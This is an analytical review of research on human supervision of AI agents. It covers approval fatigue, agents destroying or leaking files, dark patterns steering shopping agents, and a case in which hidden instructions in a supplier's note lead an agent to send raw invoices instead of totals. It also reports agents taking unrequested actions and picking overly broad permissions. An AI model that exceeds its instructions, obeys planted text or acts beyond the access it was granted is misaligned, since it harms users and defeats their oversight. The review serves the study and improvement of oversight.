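*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents destroying, corrupting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without asking. The researchers judged that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. A few reports involved both.

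In one uninformative prompt, the agent asked to run a setup file. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the file contains. People would learn little from reading such a prompt carefully, so they have even less reason to read it. Zhong and colleagues say that prompts that are both frequent and uninformative drive people to approve everything.

They also found that at least some of the damage was permanent in 40% of the cases where they could tell, so an hour is too low an estimate for some kinds of harm. If a careless approval can destroy a week's work, reading each request is worth the time even when only one in 1,000 is that harmful.

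The reports can't show how dangerous automatic approval is, because people don't file reports when an agent works without incident. If most people approve automatically, most accidents will happen to them even if automatic approval adds no risk. Fixing the approval prompts wouldn't remove all the risk, since the researchers traced more reports to the AI model (168) and to the software that runs its commands (218) than to the user.

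### Approving automatically and interrupting more often

People who stop approving each action may still be watching. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints Anthropic's analysis of how people use Claude Code. New users, with about ten sessions of experience, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is everything the agent does in response to one instruction), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and this share also grew with experience.

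Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That would be sensible if the agent had earned some trust. A person who approves each step also has less need to interrupt, because they can refuse a step instead.

But interruptions per turn may exaggerate how closely experienced users watch, because their turns may be longer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that an instruction from a novice typically set off five actions and one from an expert set off 12. If new and experienced users differ by as much, the rates per action would be

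*new users: 5% ÷ 5 = 1%; experienced users: 9% ÷ 12 = 0.75%*.

On those figures, experienced users would interrupt slightly less often per agent action. The comparison is rough because "expert" there means someone who seems to know the task's subject well, and that person may be new to Claude Code.

The same analysis offers some evidence that longer delegation can be justified. People with at least intermediate knowledge handed over more work per instruction than novices did, and 28–33% of their sessions ended in a verified success, compared with 15% for novices.

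Interruptions may be a poor defence against harmful actions, though. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupted the agent, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% said it was about to run a risky command. An agent can also place an order or reveal a password before anyone has time to stop it.

### Checking without finding the fault

Someone can supervise actively and still miss a fault. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a mistake that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. The researchers then traced how far each person got in the 71 usable attempts at tasks with silent defects.

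| What the participant did | Attempts (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, making 28 in total. In about half the attempts, they produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, so the paper's conclusion that people never did so is too strong. In five of those attempts, they looked at the evidence without realising what it meant.

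In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 23 attempts, people checked the work only in general ways that couldn't find the fault.

Participants who missed a defect still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, since these were higher on the tasks where they caught the defect. They also spent longer on those tasks, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8.

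Approval fatigue can't explain most of this, because each person had only six tasks. But a single success may have been enough to make people relax. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the contrast may not be reliable.

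They did improve after seeing their results from the first three tasks, fixing 51% of the silent defects in the second round compared with 28% in the first.

### From code to checkout pages

Shoppers answer far fewer approval requests than developers do. Someone who approves two purchases a week takes almost two years to reach 200, while a developer might get there in a few days. So the decline that Anthropic measured within a session probably matters little for single purchases. It matters more for requests to open websites or accept terms, which can come many times in an afternoon, and for someone who orders supplies for a whole office.

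An order summary is also quicker to read than a computer command. For a buyer who values their time at £20 an hour, a £4.99 charge is worth about 15 minutes. If reading each summary takes ten seconds, it is worthwhile when more than one order in 90 carries such a charge. But if the summary doesn't list the charge, the buyer is in the same position as the developer approving a setup file.

Justified trust is harder to establish in shopping than in coding. Bad code often fails a test or breaks something. Zhong and colleagues found that 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, counting only the file reports where this could be determined. A subscription that renews at £6 a month causes no such failure. A user who overlooks problems in ten of 100 approved orders may feel as sure of the agent as a user whose 100 orders had no problems.

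Most of the software evidence also concerns unintended mistakes. Only 21 of the 290 file reports involved instructions planted by an attacker, and the code reviewers were mostly judging honest attempts at useful changes. The closest test is Anthropic's planted command, which was clearly dangerous. But a shop would make an unwanted charge look like part of an ordinary order, so supervisors could miss it even if they were still reading.

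## Does oversight reduce vulnerability or add to it?

The case for supervising an agent rests on the idea that two checks are safer than one. If the agent leaves the protection box ticked, the supervisor may still notice the £4.99 charge and stop the order. This assumes that people and agents make different errors, that the supervisor looks where the trick is, that she has enough evidence to judge it, and that she steps in. But the order summary may not contain that evidence, or she may see the charge and approve it anyway. The argument also assumes that supervision makes nothing else worse, though she could grow careless because an agent is doing the work.

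### When a supervisor helps

Suppose the agent falls for a trick with probability *a*. When it does, the supervisor misses the problem with probability *m*. When the agent acts correctly, she wrongly overturns its action with probability *h*. Then

*chance that the pair fails = am + (1 − a)h*.

The term *am* covers manipulations that get past both the agent and the supervisor, and *(1 − a)h* covers good actions that the supervisor spoils. For example, she might cancel an order for the right lamp because the total looks odd, and so end up without it even though nobody manipulated her.

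In *DECEPTICON*, a large 2025 test of agents, the agents fell for around 70% of the tricks (*a* ≈ 0.70), and people working alone fell for 31%. If the supervisor never overturns a good action (*h* = 0), supervision beats working alone only if 0.70*m* is less than 0.31, so *m* must be below about 44%. A supervisor who misses half of the agent's mistakes lets 35% of the tricks through, which is more than people fell for alone.

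Better agents change the sum. Yang, Cheng and Xie's *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes a defence that reduced *a* to 0.045 on another test. With *m* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.05,

*0.045 × 0.5 + 0.955 × 0.05 ≈ 0.023 + 0.048 ≈ 7%*,

which is worse than the 4.5% the agent manages alone. The supervisor has again halved the manipulations, but she has spoiled about twice as many good actions as she prevented bad ones. Whether that is a bad bargain depends on the costs. On these numbers, supervision is worth having if wrongly stopping an order costs less than about half as much as a successful manipulation. Repeating a lamp order might cost more than that, measured against £4.99, but repeating a request is a small price for keeping medical records private.

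The answer also depends on what we compare supervision with. If *m* is 0.5, *h* is 0.05 and both kinds of failure count equally, a supervised agent does better than an unsupervised one when *a* is above about 9%, and better than a person who fails 31% of the time when *a* is below about 58%. Between those limits, supervision does better than both alternatives. People who say that oversight works and people who say that it makes things worse may be comparing it with different alternatives.

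### How often agents fall for dark patterns

The people in *DECEPTICON* did 600 tasks on generated websites and 1,000 on archived copies of real ones, and nobody told them to expect dark patterns. Across all six agents and both kinds of site, dark patterns steered agents in 55.0% to 78.5% of tasks. The figure of over 70% in the paper's summary fits only the four simplest agents on the generated sites.

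In *SusBench*, people and agents avoided dark patterns about equally well. A browser extension added the dark patterns to 55 live shopping sites, convincingly enough that 25 of the 29 participants thought the sites were responsible. An agent running on GPT-5 fell for about 32% of these dark patterns, while another agent running on the same model fell for 71% of those on *DECEPTICON*'s generated sites. So *a* varies even for the same model, depending on the software around it and how hard the dark patterns are to avoid.

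Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, built a third test, TrickyArena, with shopping, news, streaming and health sites. The table compares the share of tricks that succeeded.

| Test | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| *DECEPTICON*, generated sites | 31.0% | 59.6–78.5% |
| *DECEPTICON*, archived real sites | 33.4% | 55.0–71.4% |
| *SusBench* | 32.5% | 31.7–37.6% |
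| TrickyArena, one dark pattern at a time (Ersoy and colleagues) | Not tested | 41% on average |
| TrickyArena, newer agent (Yang and colleagues) | Not tested | 29.5%, or 4.5% with the defence |

Yang and colleagues' defence, Veer, works out what a click would do before the agent makes it. Pressing "Pay" is a sensible step in buying a lamp, but if the shop has slipped a warranty into the cart, Veer removes it before letting the agent pay. Veer failed in four of 88 cases (4.5%). When sites combined several dark patterns, the failure rate was 14.7%, down from 54.4% without the defence. On a set of shopping tasks called WebDecept, the failure rate was 0.3%, but the agent finished just 41% of them.

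Defences don't always carry over to new sites. In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a separate program to judge each click and block the deceptive ones, and report that it reduced successful deception by 53.8%. When Yang and colleagues adapted this defence to TrickyArena, the agent fell for slightly more tricks than it did with no defence (34.1% against 29.5%). Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their result is still a reason to expect the 4.5% figure to rise on shops unlike those in the test.

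### Whether better agents are harder to manipulate

Two of these studies suggest that more capable agents are more vulnerable. Ersoy and colleagues found that the agents best at completing tasks were the most vulnerable. In *DECEPTICON*, dark patterns succeeded 38.5% of the time against the smallest version of one model and 73.7% of the time against the largest. Some of that difference may only mean that weak agents failed before they reached the dark pattern, since the smallest version completed 11.7% of its tasks.

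More reasoning also made one model do worse. When allowed only a little reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed a pop-up for an air fryer as "classic marketing". When allowed much more, it closed the pop-up but later treated the advert as a possible sign of a worthwhile product and bought the air fryer. But OpenAI's o3 did no worse with more reasoning.

Newer agents show the opposite trend. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in nine online marketplaces where exactly one product best met each request. Every task was run with and without steering, such as sponsored placement and charges that appear late. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time without steering and 17.3% with it. But in the general shop, GPT-5.6 Sol's score under steering rose from 51.7% with low reasoning effort to 90.0% with high effort, and newer generations did better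 than older ones.

Missing the best product is a broader failure than being tricked into an unwanted charge. In a catalogue with 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol never bought the best product under steering because it always stopped on the first page. Few human shoppers would read all 88 pages either. Li and colleagues found clearer evidence of manipulation when they moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot. Agents never bought it in its usual place, but they bought it in 48 of 60 attempts when it was in the sponsored slot.

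### Whether people and agents miss the same tricks

A second check helps most when it fails on different occasions from the first. The *SusBench* results can be used to estimate how far that holds for people and agents. The table gives failure rates for people and for the best agent. The last column multiplies the two rates to estimate how often both would fail if their mistakes were unrelated within each type of dark pattern.

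| Dark pattern | People | Best agent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 82.4% | 91.4% | 75.3% |
| Preselection | 55.9% | 63.3% | 35.4% |
| Trick wording | 53.3% | 57.1% | 30.4% |
| Disguised advert | 40.0% | 31.0% | 12.4% |
| Confirmshaming | 14.7% | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| Pop-up advert | 13.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Fake social proof | 9.1% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Forced action | 8.3% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| False hierarchy | 0% | 0% | 0% |
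| Average | 30.8% | 29.4% | 17.3% |

If people's mistakes were independent of the agent's, both would fail on about 9% of tricks (30.8% × 29.4%). Because they share weak spots, they both fail on 17%. In the formula, *m* is therefore 17.3 ÷ 29.4, or 59%, although people on their own fail only 31% of the time. This assumes that a supervisor spots each kind of trick as often as a shopper does, which may be too generous if she sees less of the page.

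The same calculation for *DECEPTICON* is more encouraging. Its GPT-5 agent fell for 89% of the social proof tricks, while people fell for only 18%, and the gap for urgency was similar. Both the agent and people did poorly with sneaking and obstruction, which include tricks like the lamp page's ticked box. But overall *m* is about 33%, no higher than people's average failure rate. The premise that people and agents make different errors is therefore reasonable for an agent that accepts any claim about popularity, but weak for one that already does about as well as a person.

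Agents also make different mistakes. In *SusBench*, agents that saw only screenshots often failed to find the faint button that closes a pop-up, while agents that also read the page's code almost always found it. With disguised adverts, the screenshot agents did better than all three agents that could read the code. A second agent of a different kind might therefore catch mistakes that the first agent and a person would both make.

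The checker can be a second copy of the same model. *Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents grant only the access a task needs, for instance to one file instead of a whole folder. When the page both highlighted and preselected broader access, three agents completed 98–100% of their tasks but chose the right permission in only 12–40% of cases (40% for GPT-6 Luna). Wang and colleagues then had a second copy of the same model check the choice from a plain list of the options, without seeing the screen. If the two copies still disagreed after reconsidering, the checker's choice was used. This raised the share of correct permissions to 96–100%.

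When one of the agents checked its own choice against the same screen, its score rose only from 26% to 40%. The checker was useful because it couldn't see the bright button or the preselected option. A human supervisor might benefit in the same way from a plain list of what the order contains. But the agent has to compile that list, and if it leaves out the protection charge, whoever checks the list won't know to object.

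### Whether the supervisor looks in the right place

In Tang and colleagues' 22-person experiment, supervisors tended to look only where the agent went. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more broadly how the form of supervision matters in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. They had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four strategies, which differed in how the person and agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved.

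The oversight strategy more reliably affected how often people faced a problematic action than whether they corrected one they could see. Plan-based strategies led to fewer problematic actions but did not improve people's interventions to the same extent. Interviews suggested that people intervened when a risky moment seemed to call for a decision, but involving them more did not guarantee that they would see it that way.

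Supervisors also need some knowledge of the task to look in the right place. A primer from the Social Science Research Council lists knowledge of the system as one of four things oversight requires, along with observation, control and timely intervention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, knowledge of the task seemed to matter more. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are unreliable. For shopping, the relevant knowledge might be what shops tend to add at checkout.

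### Whether the supervisor has the evidence

Even an attentive supervisor can't judge details that an agent's permission request leaves out. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that approving it would break their rule.

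Hossain and colleagues randomly assigned each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and had them judge six harmful requests and six good ones. The plainest screen briefly described the action, and another added its exact details. A third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The last, which they call a ledger, held the same facts as the log but stated the action's consequence in one sentence, with links to the events behind it.

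These results give measured values for *m* and *h*. The two right-hand columns show what the formula gives with those values for a weak agent and a well-defended one.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved (*m*) | Good requests refused (*h*) | Pair fails if *a* = 0.70 | Pair fails if *a* = 0.045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 41.0% | 10.4% |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 33.3% | 11.5% |
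| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 26.5% | 13.4% |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 14.2% | 21.2% | 14.6% |

For the weak agent, better evidence takes supervision from worse than working alone (31%) to clearly better. For the well-defended agent, the most informative screen leads to the most errors in total, because people refuse more good requests than bad ones. If only manipulations count, the ledger still does best, letting through 1.1%, compared with 2.5% for the brief description.

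The right-hand column probably exaggerates the harm. Half of the requests in the experiment were dangerous, so people had good reason to be suspicious. If only one in twenty had been dangerous, people would probably have refused fewer good requests and missed more bad ones. The requests also concerned email, documents and procurement, not dark patterns, so the values of *m* and *h* are only a guide.

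Most of the improvement came from adding information. The ledger's advantage over the log is less certain. It was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the data are consistent with anything from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. For a harmful chain that ran through several files, the ledger was no better than the log. Reading the evidence also lengthened the median decision, from 16 seconds with the brief description to 39 with the log and 33 with the ledger.

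### Whether the supervisor steps in

People also approve actions when they have the evidence to refuse them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action individually, and another relied on automated review. The rest first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

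Setting rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people who set rules blocked less of the agent's overreach. They let through 148 of 245 unrequested actions, or 60%. The share was about 20 points lower when people approved each action and about 14 points lower with automated review. Only 15 of the 148 actions ran under an "allow" rule, and people approved the other 133 when the agent asked.

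People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt arrived. That doesn't explain why they then approved more than people without rules did. Having set the rules, they may have assumed that anything that reached them was more or less in order. Yan compared whole systems that differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why.

Even when prompted about every action, people allowed roughly 40% of the overreach. That puts *m* just under 44%, the level at which supervising the weak agent stops being better than shopping alone.

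### Whether supervision changes the people who do it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that *m* isn't fixed, because "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more steps than anyone can follow, so its supervisor starts to approve them based on a fluent summary. She practises the task less and becomes worse at judging it, as Bainbridge argued of plant operators. If the developer treats her approvals as a sign of good work, training may favour agents whose plans are easy to approve, which would weaken her scrutiny further.

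Some parts of this argument have better support than others. Approval does become more routine, and testers in Anthropic's experiment missed more planted commands later in a session. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mostly from other uses of AI. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite measurements of brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot, a task very different from checking an order. They present the training loop as a possibility, not as an observed effect.

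Mitchell and colleagues also reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and expects authorisation. They argue that better explanations won't solve the problem either, since explanations can increase misplaced trust and do nothing about tired reviewers.

Another objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with what users want. One reply is that this relies on progress nobody has demonstrated. For dark patterns, the objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because an agent that falls for only 4.5% of tricks leaves a supervisor little to catch. But even a well-defended agent cannot know whether a user wants insurance on a lamp if she has never said so.

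Supervision may also change the agent's behaviour. In *SusBench*, OpenAI's agent often stopped to ask for confirmation, and another model answered "yes" whenever it requested permission. The agent avoided 63.7% of the dark patterns under those conditions. An agent designed to consult its user passes some of the hardest decisions to her, so its safety depends on how she answers.

### Evidence from other work with AI

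Research on whether people improve on AI long predates shopping agents. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reviewed more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). The combinations fell short of that baseline on decision tasks but did better at creating content.

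Relative ability mattered most. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a *g* of +0.46 when people were better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better. This fits the formula, since a strong supervisor catches a weak agent's mistakes, while a weak supervisor of a strong agent mainly adds mistakes of her own.

Most of those AI systems predated chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract data. Across 420 papers, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself.

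People and AI working together did better when they handled different parts of the task. A shopper, for example, might decide what she wants and how much to spend, and leave the searching and form-filling to the agent. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the averages can't predict how a particular shopper will do on a manipulative page.

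### Keeping a person for consequential acts

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that oversight "should be designed, not assumed", with a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions such as transferring money or deleting files. On this view, a person is there partly to keep the agent doing what the user wants. Defenders of human confirmation don't usually claim that people are excellent checkers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* cites three earlier systems in which agents working with a person outperformed fully autonomous ones. However, those agents were weaker than today's, so a person had more to add.

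Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, people must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, stay alert to automation bias, and override or reverse what the system does. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so a lamp-buying agent would probably fall outside the rule. The Act's duties also can't ensure that people use these abilities, and a system could formally meet them while its users approved everything.

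The two positions are closer than they sound, because Mitchell and colleagues want to improve oversight, not reduce it, and some of their proposals also appear in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*. The strongest reason for keeping confirmation is the harm done by irreversible mistakes. If a manipulation does a hundred times as much harm as a wrongly refused action, a supervisor who halves the risk is worth having even when *a* is 0.045 and she refuses one good action in twenty. When a buyer can cancel a £4.99 charge the next day, an automated check and an easy refund may serve the buyer better than confirmation.

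### Remedies and what each repairs

**Confirmations that show evidence** help supervisors who would refuse if they knew what they were approving. The request should show the user's original instruction beside the exact order, such as "one lamp, £30" next to "one lamp, £30; two-year protection, £4.99". Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that this lowers *m* and somewhat raises *h*. The evidence must also be independent of the agent's own account. Their monitoring program, which records the agent's actions, found 89.2% of the violations in a separate test, so roughly one in nine would never have reached the supervisor.

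Recording a preference in advance helps for a related reason. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. A shopper who has written "no insurance" can then check the order against that note. A similar approach helped an agent tested by Li and colleagues. When it had to establish the user's objective before browsing and check its decision before buying, it made the best purchase 66.7% of the time, up from 11.7%.

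**Letting either the agent or its supervisor start a handover** covers two gaps in attention. Microsoft is introducing a feature that lets its agent refer a decision to a named person when it needs confirmation or information. This helps when the supervisor is looking elsewhere, but only if the agent detects that there is something to ask, and agents often miss the trick. With a pause button, the supervisor can step in even when the agent has detected nothing wrong, but only if she is watching. A product therefore needs both features, plus a pause before payment to give her time to press the button.

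**Fewer, more serious prompts** are meant to make people more likely to step in. But in Yan's experiment, people with fewer prompts approved more of the agent's overreach, which suggests that reducing the number isn't enough. A firm rule such as "never add paid extras" would leave the user no decision to make about extras at checkout, whereas "ask me about spending" leaves the decision until then. Someone also has to rank the risks to choose which prompts to keep, and a shop can disguise those risks. Drafts and cancellable orders help too, because they reduce the damage from anything the user fails to catch.

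**Planted test errors** show whether a supervisor is still checking. Mitchell and colleagues propose adding known mistakes to an agent's output and treating a miss as a reason for a break, a change of duties or retraining. This is the only remedy here that measures *m* directly, but a useful measurement takes many tests. If someone catches five of ten planted charges, her true miss rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. An office that places thousands of orders could run enough tests to narrow that range, but a household that buys two things a week could not.

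Tests may also improve attention, since people watch more carefully for things they have recently found. The effect may be brief, since the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* seemed to check less carefully after one correct task. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results to rate staff. The tests could also teach people to refuse anything unusual, which would raise *h*.

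**Rotation and breaks** address the ways supervision wears people down, and they don't rely on a tired person noticing that she is tired. An office buyer who alternates between supervising purchases and making some herself might also stay familiar with what shops add at the checkout. Neither measure is much help to someone approving one lamp order at home.
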